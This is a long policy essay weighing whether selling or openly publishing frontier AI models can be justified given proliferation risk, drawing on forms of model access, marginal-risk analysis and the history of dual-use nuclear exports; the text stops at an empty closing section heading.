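# Whether Commercial Release of Frontier AI Models Can Be Justified Given the Risk of Proliferation

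## What does it mean to release a frontier AI model, and what counts as proliferation?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at the time. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build such models and sell access to them. Some of the capabilities they sell are also useful to attackers. A model that can repair complicated software can usually break into it too, and one that helps a biologist plan an experiment may help someone else plan a weapon. Critics therefore compare the sale of these models to the spread of nuclear technology. Defenders reply that rivals will soon offer the same capabilities, that the people who protect computer networks and public health also need them, and that safeguards can stop the worst uses.

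Suppose a company has trained a model that finds and exploits software flaws better than nearly all human experts. The research institute Epoch AI treats these as separate skills, because an attacker must first find a weakness and then work out the exact input that uses it to cause a crash or a break-in. A bank could use the model to repair its systems before anyone attacks them, but a criminal gang could use it to attack the bank. The company must decide whether to sell it. Anthropic faced this decision in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which the company said surpassed all but the most skilled human security researchers (Quartz, 2026). It kept the model off general sale because, according to its *System Card* (2026), the skills that help defenders could "also accelerate offensive exploitation" if they were broadly available.

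### Forms of access

The word "release" covers several ways of giving people access to a model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted, cloud-based, downloadable and fully open. Four options matter most for a model with dangerous abilities.

| Form of access | What the recipient gets | Can the provider monitor use? | Can the provider withdraw access? |
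|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing; only the company's own staff use the model | Yes | Yes |
| Trusted access | Vetted users query the model on the provider's servers, often with fewer safeguards | Yes | Yes |
| Public hosted access with safeguards | Any customer can query the model, except where safeguards block the request | Yes, across a very large number of users | Yes |
| Open weights | A complete copy to run, alter and pass on | No | No |

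Commercial release means offering a model to paying customers or to the public, usually through public hosted access. A safeguard is any measure that keeps users from a model's dangerous abilities, such as a classifier that blocks or reroutes certain requests. One line of models can move through several forms of release quickly. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. In April the company opened it to launch partners and more than 40 other organisations under *Project Glasswing*, a programme for defending critical software. In June, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company put a model of the same class, Fable 5, on public sale with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological questions.

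Hosted access gives the provider real control, but less than the table might suggest. Security testers and attackers may both ask a model to find flaws in a program, so a provider that reads every request still has to tell them apart. The provider can close an account, but it cannot take back an exploit that the account holder has already saved. This control also has drawbacks for honest users, since it exposes their requests to the provider and can shut out people who cannot pay or do not qualify, as Commey (2026) notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*.

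Releasing a model with open weights means publishing the numerical parameters that hold what it learned in training. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes this as having "no undo button", whereas a company that keeps a model closed can still open it later. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five properties that distinguish open models: more people can get them, users can customise them more deeply, users can run them on their own machines, the developer cannot rescind access, and the developer can barely monitor use. Customising includes removing the safeguards.

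Anyone who downloads a model's weights still needs the computing infrastructure to run them, which is why *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani et al., 2025) separates release from access. For the largest models, this is a serious hurdle. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) concludes that it concentrates the misuse risk among well-resourced actors, but adds that ordinary users can get around it by downloading a model that a professional team has stripped of safeguards and republished. The framework, which the Chinese developer Z.AI co-wrote, recommends intermediate steps before full publication. With GLM-5.3, vetted security partners tested the model first, hosted access followed, and the weights came last.

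### Proliferation, and to whom

Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to actors who did not have it, whether by sale, copying, theft or independent development. A model's capability is dangerous if it could help someone cause mass harm, chiefly through cyberattack, biology or automated AI research. The term "proliferation" comes from nuclear arms control, but AI companies now use it to describe their own products. Anthropic warned in its announcement of Mythos Preview that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

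Release does not always lead to proliferation, and capability can also spread without any release, as when a thief copies the weights or a second laboratory reaches the same level through its own research. In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) expected much of the spread to come through small, hidden and decentralised models that regulators would struggle to detect. One firm's restraint also does not bind others, so a company may freely publish a model that a competitor would have judged too dangerous to open, as Özcan and colleagues observed.

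In a hosted release, customers can get answers from the model for as long as the provider allows, but they don't receive a copy of it. If the safeguards hold, a customer may get no dangerous capability. If they fail, the customer can use the capability but doesn't possess it. The difference between use and possession matters a great deal to a government that wants a permanent capability of its own, but less than it seems to a criminal who needs one working exploit. Customers can also gain possession of a capability indirectly through distillation, which means training another model on the answers.

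How worrying proliferation is depends on who receives the capability. The strategic worry is that rival states and companies could use it to gain a permanent military, intelligence or commercial advantage. These recipients also have the most other ways to get it. Commey lists stealing weights, distillation, buying access through intermediaries and using comparable foreign models, so refusing to sell to them may delay them but not stop them.

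Well-resourced criminals want money and can pay for tools. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) summarises a classification by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, that puts cybercrime syndicates in the middle of five tiers of attacker. Amateurs and lone professionals with a few weeks and up to $10,000 to spend rank below them, and the leading state-level institutions rank above them. A syndicate may already employ people who can write exploits, in which case a model would mainly let it attack more targets at lower cost.

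Almost all customers among the general public mean no harm, but if one in a million did mean harm, a service with 100 million users would have 100 such customers. Most of these people have no skilled staff or stolen model to rely on, so a release changes what they can do more than it changes what a state can do. Safeguards also work best against them, because a casual attacker may give up at an obstacle that a state agency would get past.

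Researchers measure that change as uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than without it, and they estimate it through experiments. In a March 2026 trial that Zhang describes, novices who could use several frontier models were about four times as accurate on tasks testing biosecurity knowledge as novices who could use only ordinary internet search. Accuracy on such tasks does not show that someone could build a weapon, and results vary with the choice of participants, tasks and time allowed.

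Developers disagree about which attackers' uplift they should measure. Zhang compared twelve developers' safety policies, which commit a company to extra precautions once a model passes a stated level of capability. Amazon's policy refers to "a non-subject matter expert" for biological and similar weapons. The start-up Magic's policy on cyberattacks describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker in either field. A company's report that a model is safe to release therefore means little unless readers know which attackers the company considered.

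### Total risk and marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what already exists through other models, tools and sources. For example, a model that gives accurate facts about a dangerous pathogen adds little risk if the same facts are on Wikipedia. Kapoor and colleagues made the idea central to the debate on open models. They argued that a study of misuse should identify the threat, establish the existing risk and defences, show what risk the model adds, assess how easily society could defend against that added risk, and state its assumptions. They checked seven earlier studies against this list and found six incomplete.

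The method gave opposite results in two cases. The marginal risk of automated searches for software flaws was low in 2024, because attackers had long had other automated tools and defenders could use the new ones too. The marginal risk was considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open models let non-experts produce images that once took skill to make. Such results go out of date as models improve. The one for software flaws assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Two years later, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked the model for an exploit in the evening and found a complete, working one the next morning, something none of the older tools offered beginners.

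Total and marginal risk can lead to different conclusions about a release. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack is 1%, and company A's release raises it to 3%. Company B then releases an equivalent model, which raises it to 3.1%. B's marginal risk is only 0.1 percentage points, but the total risk is now about three times what it was before either release. A government would be right to see the total risk as a reason to act, and B would also be right that stopping B alone would achieve almost nothing.

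The choice of baseline causes more trouble. If A expects B to release next month whatever happens, A can include B's model in its baseline, and it too will find that it adds a tenth of a point. Each company then calls its own contribution negligible, although together they have added 2.1 points. Tse and colleagues also warn that small increases from successive releases can compound into a large one, even when each release looks acceptable on its own. Marginal risk is the right measure of the difference one company's decision makes, but it is a poor guide to whether the overall situation is tolerable.

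### The argument against release

The case against selling the model in the opening example runs as follows.

1. The model has a capability that could help someone cause a catastrophe.
2. Releasing the model spreads that capability to people who did not have it, some of whom would use it for harm.
3. Nobody can undo the spread.
4. The company takes the revenue from the release but would not bear most of the cost of a catastrophe.
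5. Therefore the company should not release the model.

The strength of the proliferation argument depends heavily on the form of access. Nobody can undo the spread of open weights, but with hosted access that is true only of what users have already extracted. The claim that release spreads the capability weakens if safeguards work, or if the people who gain access could soon get an equivalent elsewhere.

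Who bears the harm from a release affects whether anyone should trust the company's own judgement, but not how dangerous the release is, since a charity that gave the same model away would do the same damage. Commey writes a private laboratory's objective as *π − χJ*, where *π* is profit, *J* is the expected harm discounted over time, and *χ* is the share of that harm that the laboratory itself bears. If *χ* is 1%, a release that makes $2 billion in profit and causes $100 billion of expected harm still leaves the laboratory $1 billion ahead. Economists call the remaining $99 billion an externality, meaning harm that falls on people other than the one who decides.

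Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion also requires that withholding the model would leave the world better off, after counting what people, including those who defend software, lose by not having it. Carlini and colleagues expect models of this kind to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but warn that attackers could gain first if laboratories release carelessly. Analyzing marginal risk cannot establish this further premise by itself, because, as Kapoor and colleagues noted, their method does not weigh risks against benefits or count the downsides of not releasing.

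### Two senses of "justified"

In one sense, a release is justified if its expected outcomes are better than those of the realistic alternative. The comparison weighs benefits against harms by their probability, with an allowance for irreversible losses. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which alternative is realistic. If a company withholds its model, rivals will still work toward the same capability and thieves will still try to steal the model. The alternative may also be a narrower release. A public launch whose benefits exceed its harms would still fail this test if six months of trusted access beforehand would have led to better outcomes.

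In the other sense, a release is justified if the people exposed to the risk could reasonably accept it and someone entitled to make the decision has made it. People cannot demand that others never put them at risk, since that would rule out driving a car. But it is not enough for the total benefits to outweigh the total harms, because some people may bear the risk while others get the benefits. Patients of a hospital with outdated software may never use the model, own no shares in its maker, and have no say in its release. If a company can expose them to attack without having to answer to anyone, they have grounds for complaint even if no attack happens.

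A company that correctly calculates that a release would lower the expected harm to those patients passes the test of outcomes, but it could still fail the test of entitlement because it has no authority to take that risk on their behalf. A legislature might have that authority and still approve a release that makes the patients less safe.

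## What happened when dual-use nuclear technology was sold commercially?

Since the 1950s, governments have had to decide whether companies may sell "dual-use" nuclear technology, which has civilian purposes but could also help a buyer make weapons. For example, Fuhrmann recounts in *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy* (2008) that in 1998 Iraq ordered several hospital machines that break up kidney stones, along with 120 spare electronic switches that can also detonate a nuclear weapon. Germany approved the export of the machines, but the spare switches never arrived.

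### Reactor fuel and bomb fuel

The hardest step in building a nuclear weapon is obtaining fissile material, which in practice means highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Kroenig notes in *Importing the Bomb* (2009) that international inspectors assume 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium are enough for a basic device. Both materials come from processes that can also make fuel for power stations.

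Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the type of uranium atom that splits most readily. Natural uranium has about 7 of these atoms in every 1,000. Removing 825 of the other atoms leaves 175, so uranium-235 makes up 4%, about what a power reactor needs. Removing another 167 leaves 8 atoms, 7 of them uranium-235, which is close to the 90% used in weapons. Real plants lose some uranium-235 along the way, but enriching uranium enough for a reactor still takes most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb.

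Plutonium forms inside uranium fuel while a reactor runs. Reprocessing dissolves the used fuel and separates out the plutonium, which the owner can then put into new reactor fuel or a weapon. Without a reprocessing plant, the plutonium stays in the intensely radioactive used fuel. A company that sells a power reactor therefore gives the buyer much less help towards a bomb than one that sells an enrichment or reprocessing plant.

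These plants are also easier to monitor than the rest of a weapons programme because they usually need large buildings or give off detectable emissions, whereas a state can do the final assembly of a weapon in a small laboratory. For this reason, Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, describe the production of fissile material as both the main constraint on a state seeking nuclear weapons and the main warning sign for everyone else.

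### Atoms for Peace and the treaty

In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that countries share nuclear technology for peaceful purposes under international supervision. The American programme that followed, Atoms for Peace, provided reactors, materials and training to many countries. In the 1960s the United States supplied Iran with a research reactor and weapons-grade uranium to fuel it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects civilian facilities to check that nobody diverts material to weapons.

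American officials expected nuclear exports to give the United States influence. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, quotes a 1957 report in which the National Security Council argued that the American lead in peaceful technology would make other countries more willing to accept checks on nuclear technology.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned the practice into a formal bargain. Countries that had tested nuclear weapons promised not to share weapons technology and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire weapons and accepted inspections, while keeping a right to peaceful nuclear technology. That right can cover enrichment and reprocessing, so a member can come very close to a bomb without breaking the treaty. Several countries with active weapons programmes, including India, Israel, Pakistan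 and South Africa, stayed out. In the magazine Asterisk, Carl Robichaud, who co-leads work on nuclear weapons at the funder Longview Philanthropy, compares the early treaty to "a white picket fence".

Suppliers did not reliably offer civilian nuclear help in return for restraint. Fuhrmann's dissertation found that countries pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely to receive civilian technology, and countries that had legally renounced them were less likely to. Suppliers mostly used nuclear sales to strengthen allies and to help the enemies of their enemies. Fuhrmann's later article, *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), again found little sign that concern about proliferation determined which countries received technology. The United States and the Soviet Union did collude against proliferation, but "not out of any noble goal", according to a forum of historians published by H-Diplo/ISSF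 (2015).

### India's test and the suppliers' response

India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974 with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The United States had provided the reactor's heavy water. India had built its own reprocessing plant between 1958 and 1964, but it bought chemical equipment from American and European firms and sent staff to the United States for training. Few sellers worried, because India had not yet shown much interest in nuclear explosives. By the time it did, the suppliers could not take back the equipment or the training.

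India called its nuclear explosion peaceful and had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The suppliers had relied on a promise about how India would use the technology, which proved inadequate. In 1974 the main exporters agreed on a "trigger list" of items that they would sell only if the IAEA could inspect their use. Seven countries met in London the following year to coordinate their policies, and their meetings grew into the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets voluntary export guidelines. A buyer could still accept inspections of an imported reactor and run another facility in secret or outside the agreement. The United States closed this gap for its own exports in 1978 by requiring inspections at all of a customer's nuclear facilities. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the same condition only in 1992, after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme.

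The United States also tried to block or restrict individual deals. In the 1970s Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan all sought enrichment or reprocessing technology from abroad, saying they needed it for nuclear power. According to Miller, in every case the United States stopped the export or tightened its conditions, at least in part. Canada helped by threatening to withhold power reactors from South Korea unless it gave up its planned reprocessing plant.

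### Ford, Carter and reprocessing

The American nuclear industry had expected to reprocess its spent fuel, and a private consortium had largely built a plant to do so at Barnwell, South Carolina. In October 1976 President Gerald Ford announced that the country should not go ahead with commercial reprocessing unless there was good reason to believe the world could overcome the proliferation risk. He put preventing proliferation ahead of the industry's economic interests. President Jimmy Carter went further in April 1977, deferring commercial reprocessing indefinitely and refusing federal support for Barnwell.

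Both presidents hoped that other countries would follow. Fuhrmann reports that many did stop using plutonium in civilian reactors in the 1970s and 1980s, although cheap uranium also made plutonium fuel a poor investment. France, Japan and Russia continued. Exports also continued, and Kroenig lists sensitive transfers from Germany to Brazil from 1979, France to Egypt from 1980 and China to Algeria from 1986. The American example persuaded few governments that had a strategic or commercial reason to continue, and pressure on particular sales achieved more. President Ronald Reagan lifted the ban in 1981, but commercial reprocessing did not return to the United States because it no longer made financial sense.

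### The laser enrichment licence

Ford had asked whether the proliferation risk was acceptable before allowing a technology to go ahead. In a later case, an American regulator declined to make that question part of its licensing process. In 2009 Global Laser Enrichment, then controlled by General Electric and Hitachi, applied to build a plant in Wilmington, North Carolina, that would enrich uranium using lasers that act mainly on uranium-235. Critics feared that such a plant could be smaller and use less electricity than existing ones, which would make a secret copy harder to find.

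In 2010 the American Physical Society, the main association of physicists in the United States, petitioned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to require a proliferation assessment from anyone seeking a licence for an enrichment or reprocessing plant. The commission licensed the Wilmington plant in 2012. It rejected the petition in 2013 because it considered its existing rules for protecting materials and classified information adequate. Such rules can protect designs and uranium from theft, but they do much less to address another of the critics' concerns, that a profitable plant would show other countries the method was worth developing.

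The company never built the Wilmington plant, largely because the market for enrichment weakened after the Fukushima accident in 2011. It turned instead to a site in Paducah, Kentucky, where it plans to extract more usable uranium from old government waste. In 2025 the commission accepted a licence application for that plant and began its review. In January 2026, more than a decade after the commission had approved the technology, no commercial laser enrichment plant was operating anywhere, and the Department of Energy awarded the company $28 million to continue developing it.

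### Do civilian sales spread the bomb?

Political scientists who have studied the question statistically disagree, in large part because they counted different things. Fuhrmann, in *Spreading Temptation* (2009), argues that peaceful nuclear assistance leads to weapons. Kroenig attributes the danger to a narrower class of transfers, and Miller finds that nuclear energy programmes have little or no effect.

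| Study | What counts as civilian or foreign help | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann | More than 2,000 civilian cooperation agreements, 1950–2000 | Countries with more agreements were likelier to start weapons programmes and to complete them |
| Kroenig | Weapon designs, fissile material, or help with enrichment or reprocessing, 1945–2000 | Recipients had about eight times the risk of acquiring a bomb |
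| Miller | Power reactors operating or under construction, 1954–2000 | No significant increase in weapons programmes or bombs |

Fuhrmann modelled how a country's accumulated agreements affect its chance of starting a weapons programme each year, after allowing for its wealth, industry, rivalries and alliances. Countries with more agreements had a higher chance, especially if they also faced security threats. He argues that assistance creates both the ability and the temptation to build weapons. South Africa, for example, received American training and built up a body of nuclear engineers, and its policy-makers later said that the weapons programme "came out of South Africa's technological can-do mentality".

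The agreements are a crude measure, though. By Fuhrmann's count, Japan had received 122 by 2000, Italy 112 and Belgium 93, and none of them has built a bomb. India, which has built one, had received 39. Miller points out that more than twenty countries signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Cause may also run the other way, because a government privately considering a bomb has a good reason to sign agreements before its weapons programme formally begins. Fuhrmann's finding that countries seeking weapons attracted more assistance makes this more plausible.

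Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) responded to Fuhrmann in *Correspondence*, published in the same journal as his article. Kroenig's earlier work already contained evidence against the broad claim. He had tested whether foreign help with a research or power reactor made a bomb more likely and found a negative association, which was statistically significant in some versions of the model. He suggested that the treaty's bargain might be working, with countries giving up the weapons option in return for civilian help.

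Kroenig found a large effect in the other direction for sensitive assistance. He identified twelve recipients between 1958 and 1997 and estimated that such help raised a country's risk of acquiring the bomb by 711%. Among countries that already had weapons programmes, the estimated increase was 338%. When he compared recipients only with similar countries that had received no help, the estimate rose above 1,200%.

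These percentages rest on very few cases. Only three of the twelve recipients, China, Israel and Pakistan, acquired nuclear weapons by 2000, and North Korea followed in 2006. When Kroenig removed any two of those three from the data, the result was no longer statistically significant. The case histories make his conclusion more believable. France built Israel a plutonium-producing reactor and a reprocessing plant and gave it a weapon design. China gave Pakistan a weapon design and highly enriched uranium, and its technicians stayed until Pakistan's enrichment plant was running.

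Miller's study is more relevant to companies that sell power stations because it compared countries with and without power reactors, year by year. Countries with a reactor operating or under construction had a 0.51% chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, against 0.20% for the rest. But the higher rate is based on only 4 starts in 780 country-years, compared with 11 in 5,418 for the rest. When Miller counted only operating reactors, countries with reactors had the lower rate.

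Richer and more industrial countries are more likely to have reactors and better able to build bombs. After Miller controlled for this, having a reactor operating or under construction multiplied the odds of starting a weapons programme by 1.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by more than 7. Among countries that sought the bomb, 4 of 9 with energy programmes succeeded, compared with 3 of 8 without them. Miller acknowledges that so few countries have sought nuclear weapons that his data could miss a moderate effect, but the data are evidence against the old assumption that reactors make countries much more likely to build bombs.

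Miller's explanation is political. A reactor makes a bomb technically easier to build, but it also attracts attention and gives its owner something to lose. Miller examined 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of countries that were seeking weapons. Analysts underestimated the weapons programme 14.8% of the time if the country had a reactor operating or under construction, and 51.5% of the time if it did not. They were not much more accurate about countries with reactors, because they overestimated almost half of those programmes. Countries seeking weapons also faced American sanctions in 29% of years if they had an energy programme, compared with 8.9% if they did not.

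The three sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. Help with enrichment or reprocessing was dangerous. Reactor sales were much less dangerous when they came with inspections and the buyer still needed foreign fuel. Fuhrmann's broader measure combines both kinds of help with training and research, which can give a country valuable knowledge without making it depend much on the supplier. Miller accepts that cooperation agreements may raise the risk of proliferation even though energy programmes do not, because cancelling an agreement hurts a country far less than cutting off the fuel for its power stations.

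### Why only nine countries have the bomb

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than officials in the 1960s expected. The British politician Denis Healey wrote in 1960 that no country able to build a bomb had yet resisted doing so. In 1963 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, listed eight countries that might have one within ten years. China, India, Israel and South Africa eventually built one, but Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany did not, though they were among the world's most advanced industrial countries.

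After India's test, the Central Intelligence Agency named ten more countries with the potential and incentive to build nuclear weapons. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have acquired them since then, and South Africa later dismantled its arsenal. Robichaud concludes that most countries weighed the advantages and disadvantages and decided against the bomb. American and Soviet security guarantees gave their allies less to gain from having nuclear weapons. Inspections, export controls and the threat of sanctions added to the disadvantages, and over time a norm developed that respectable countries did not seek nuclear weapons.

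Kroenig gives more weight to supply. He argues that the best predictor of whether a country acquires the bomb is its ability to get it, rather than its desire for it. Egypt asked the Soviet Union and then China for sensitive nuclear help in the 1960s. Both refused, and Egypt still has no bomb. Iraq spent billions of dollars and tried several methods of enrichment between 1981 and 1991 without producing a weapon. But ability cannot explain why Sweden and Japan have no bomb, and Pakistan and North Korea built theirs despite their lack of wealth.

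Supply controls also have a technical weakness. According to research by Scott Kemp that Miller summarises, a country with fairly modest skills could build its own gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed. Such a plant gives off almost no detectable signs, and most countries that developed centrifuges on their own did so undetected. Pressure on visible facilities can push a programme into hiding. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq acquired enrichment technology largely in secret and was probably within a few years of a basic weapon when the 1991 Gulf War ended the effort.

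The record fits the view that rich, well-protected countries mostly held back by choice, while supply controls mattered most for determined countries with weaker industries. Delaying these countries helped because it left time for governments to fall, threats to fade and outsiders to bargain. Cooperation between suppliers also mattered. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, counts seven countries that acquired the bomb in the early Cold War, two in the late Cold War, and one afterwards, when another country gave up its weapons. She attributes the improvement to the great powers' greater ability to regulate the market, and expects more proliferation as their rivalry returns.

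### What sellers could control

Commercial sales restrained buyers most when the buyers had to keep buying. Most power reactors run on enriched uranium, and in 2017 only 12 countries made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, while 31 operated nuclear power stations. When Taiwanese officials met in 1977 to discuss American demands over their nuclear programme, most said Taiwan had to accept, because it expected nuclear power to provide half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Sweden had designed its early energy programme partly to make a bomb possible, but then found that reactors running on American fuel were cheaper. The inspections that came with the fuel hindered its weapons plans.

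This leverage worked only when the supplier was willing to use it. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s, then waived them when other strategic goals took priority. In 2005, wanting a stronger counterweight to China, it agreed to resume sales of nuclear fuel and reactor parts to India, which by then had an arsenal and still had not joined the treaty. Some of the most dangerous transfers were hardly commercial, and removing the profit motive would not have prevented them. The Soviet Union, for example, "loaned" China key parts for its enrichment and reprocessing plants because it wanted a better-defended ally.

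Competition between sellers weakened the conditions that any one of them could demand. By 2017 American companies had won only four export sales among the roughly 60 reactors under construction worldwide, and Russia had become the dominant supplier. New Paradigms Forum's *A New Approach to Civil Nuclear Cooperation Policy* sets out the American government's case for exporting, which is that buyers who sign with the United States accept better safeguards than those who sign with a rival. The argument holds only if American conditions are stricter, and strict conditions can drive buyers away. The United States has sometimes asked customers to give up enrichment and reprocessing altogether, a demand known as the "gold standard", which Cleary (2012) discusses in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*. Miller opposes insisting on it, because customers can go to Russia instead and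 the United States then loses its influence over them.

Fuhrmann draws the opposite conclusion and urges suppliers to reconsider civilian assistance because he thinks no form of it is "proliferation-proof". The evidence supports Miller more than Fuhrmann on reactors and fuel. It gives very little support for selling enrichment or reprocessing plants on a promise of peaceful use, because the buyer keeps the ability to make fissile material after the contract ends. Twenty-one countries have developed such facilities without acquiring nuclear weapons, and fifteen of them had energy programmes. They remain without these weapons partly by choice, and a government that changed its mind would already have done much of the hardest work.

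## Does AI capability spread the way nuclear weapons do?

How closely the release of an AI model resembles nuclear proliferation depends first on the form of access, and then on several differences between the two technologies. Hosted access is closer to supplying reactor fuel, which the customer has to keep buying, while releasing open weights is closer to supplying an enrichment plant, which the customer keeps.

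| Property | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI | What follows for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical bottleneck | Every bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium | Training needs many advanced chips; running a finished model needs far fewer | Chip controls hinder rival developers more than people who already have the weights |
| Cost of a copy | Each bomb needs new material | Copying a file costs almost nothing | One open release can supply everyone |
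| Detection | Large plants and shipments are visible; small centrifuge plants may not be | Large data centres are visible; file transfers are not | Control has to come before publication |
| Range of uses | Mainly electricity, medicine and weapons | Most office and scientific work | Withholding a model costs the public more |
| Value for defence | Mainly the threat of retaliation | Can find and repair the flaws that attackers look for | Withholding can leave people less safe |
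| Developers | Nine states | Mostly private companies | One company's restraint does not bind the others |
| Recall | A supplier can stop the fuel but cannot take back knowledge | A provider can close hosted access but cannot recall weights | Hosted access leaves room to correct a mistake |
| Agreement about the danger | Broad since 1945 | Experts still disagree | Binding rules are harder to obtain |

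### Chips and fissile material

Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to fissile material. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024), enriching uranium takes a great deal of capital, as do making chips and training models, and both lead to products with safe and harmful uses. The paper adds that regulators can grade both inputs by measurable properties, such as uranium's enrichment level or a chip's operations per watt. The supply of chips is also highly concentrated. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) noted that the Taiwanese company TSMC made 90% of advanced AI chips, and that the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of a machine essential to producing them.

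Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that trained weights have no direct nuclear parallel. AI also differs from nuclear weapons in that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner illustrates this by imagining that the uranium needed for a bomb fell by two-thirds every year. The 25 kilograms that inspectors assume for a basic device would shrink to about 300 grams after four years and to less than 4 grams after eight. Eventually inspectors would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil naturally contains traces of uranium.

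Toner wrote in 2025 that a task which once needed a world-class computing cluster could often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later, whereas bomb-making has not changed in this way. She therefore separates limiting who can train the most advanced models from keeping a fixed ability out of reach. Governments can limit who trains the most advanced models by controlling chips, because those models always need the most computing power. But most fears about releasing a model concern fixed abilities, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, and these get harder to keep out of reach every year.

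### Selling electricity or giving away the bomb

A company that sells hosted access to a model keeps the model and can cut customers off, just as a reactor operator that sells electricity keeps the plant and can cut off the supply. This gives the provider some of the leverage that the United States had over Taiwan's reactors, as long as customers cannot easily switch to another provider. Unlike electricity, which cannot be made into a bomb, a model's answers may include a working exploit or help train another model. Providers therefore try to refuse dangerous requests, as a power company would have to if it also answered its customers' questions about nuclear engineering.

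Publishing open weights resembles giving away a weapon's design together with its fissile material. The weights can spread further, because any number of people can copy the same file, while a piece of plutonium can go into only one bomb. A model is not itself a weapon, though, and a large one is useless without the hardware to run it. It may give a hacker nearly everything an attack requires, but someone planning a biological attack would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. Most people who download a model also want it for ordinary work, unlike people who want a bomb design.

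Preventing misuse or spread is nearly impossible once a model's weights are published, but the provider of a hosted model can still guard the weights and tighten the safeguards after learning of an attack. Critics of the nuclear analogy sometimes overlook this difference. Klyman and Piliero (2024), for example, write in *AI and the A-bomb* that once companies have developed advanced models, preventing misuse or spread will be "next to impossible due to the nature of software".

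A government can find out who is training the largest AI models much more easily than it can find out who has obtained a copy of one. Klyman and Piliero observe that intelligence agencies can fairly easily notice reactors, centrifuges and scientists moving across borders, whereas a model can cross a border as a file. The difference between the two technologies is smaller during development, because a data centre large enough to train a frontier model is hard to hide, and several countries built centrifuges without anyone noticing.

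### A technology with many uses

The most common objection to the nuclear comparison is that AI is a general-purpose technology. Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz make it in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They point out that nuclear power provides less than 10% of the world's energy and that the most important geopolitical use of nuclear technology is the weapon. Most uses of AI are commercial, and many military ones, such as planning maintenance, involve no weapon. Withholding a frontier model therefore hurts more kinds of users, including programmers, doctors and researchers, than refusing to sell an enrichment plant, which denies the customer one way of making reactor fuel.

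Klyman and Piliero add that the line between civilian and military use is sharp for nuclear technology but not for AI. The same model that helps scientists make new drugs could help a terrorist make a nerve agent. They overstate how sharp the nuclear line is when they describe reprocessing as having no peaceful purpose, since France and Japan have reprocessed fuel for their power stations. Still, a nuclear supplier can sell fuel without selling the plant that makes it, whereas an AI company cannot easily sell a model that can repair software but not break into it. The company therefore has to rely on safeguards that screen each request.

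AI is also more useful for defence than nuclear weapons are. A bomb protects a country mainly through the threat of retaliation, whereas a hospital can use a model to find and fix weaknesses in its own systems. Earlier tools also helped defenders in this way. Fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks, found flaws at a scale no human could match. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, notes that these tools have been freely available for years and became central to defence. AI helps defenders less in biology, because a person who learns how to make a virus more dangerous can act on the knowledge long before anyone else can develop, test and distribute a vaccine. Withholding a model's biological abilities therefore hurts defenders less than withholding its software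 skills.

Kahn and Horowitz also argue that nuclear weapons have a "binary" value, because even one old bomb changes how other countries treat its owner, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation, warns that equating AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack encourages all-or-nothing thinking. The argument that AI's value rises gradually works for competition between states, since an army with a year-old model has little advantage over one with a newer model. It works less well for criminals and terrorists, because a novice who can carry out an attack that was beyond him last year has crossed a threshold, even if better models exist elsewhere.

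### Who builds it, and who agrees that it is dangerous

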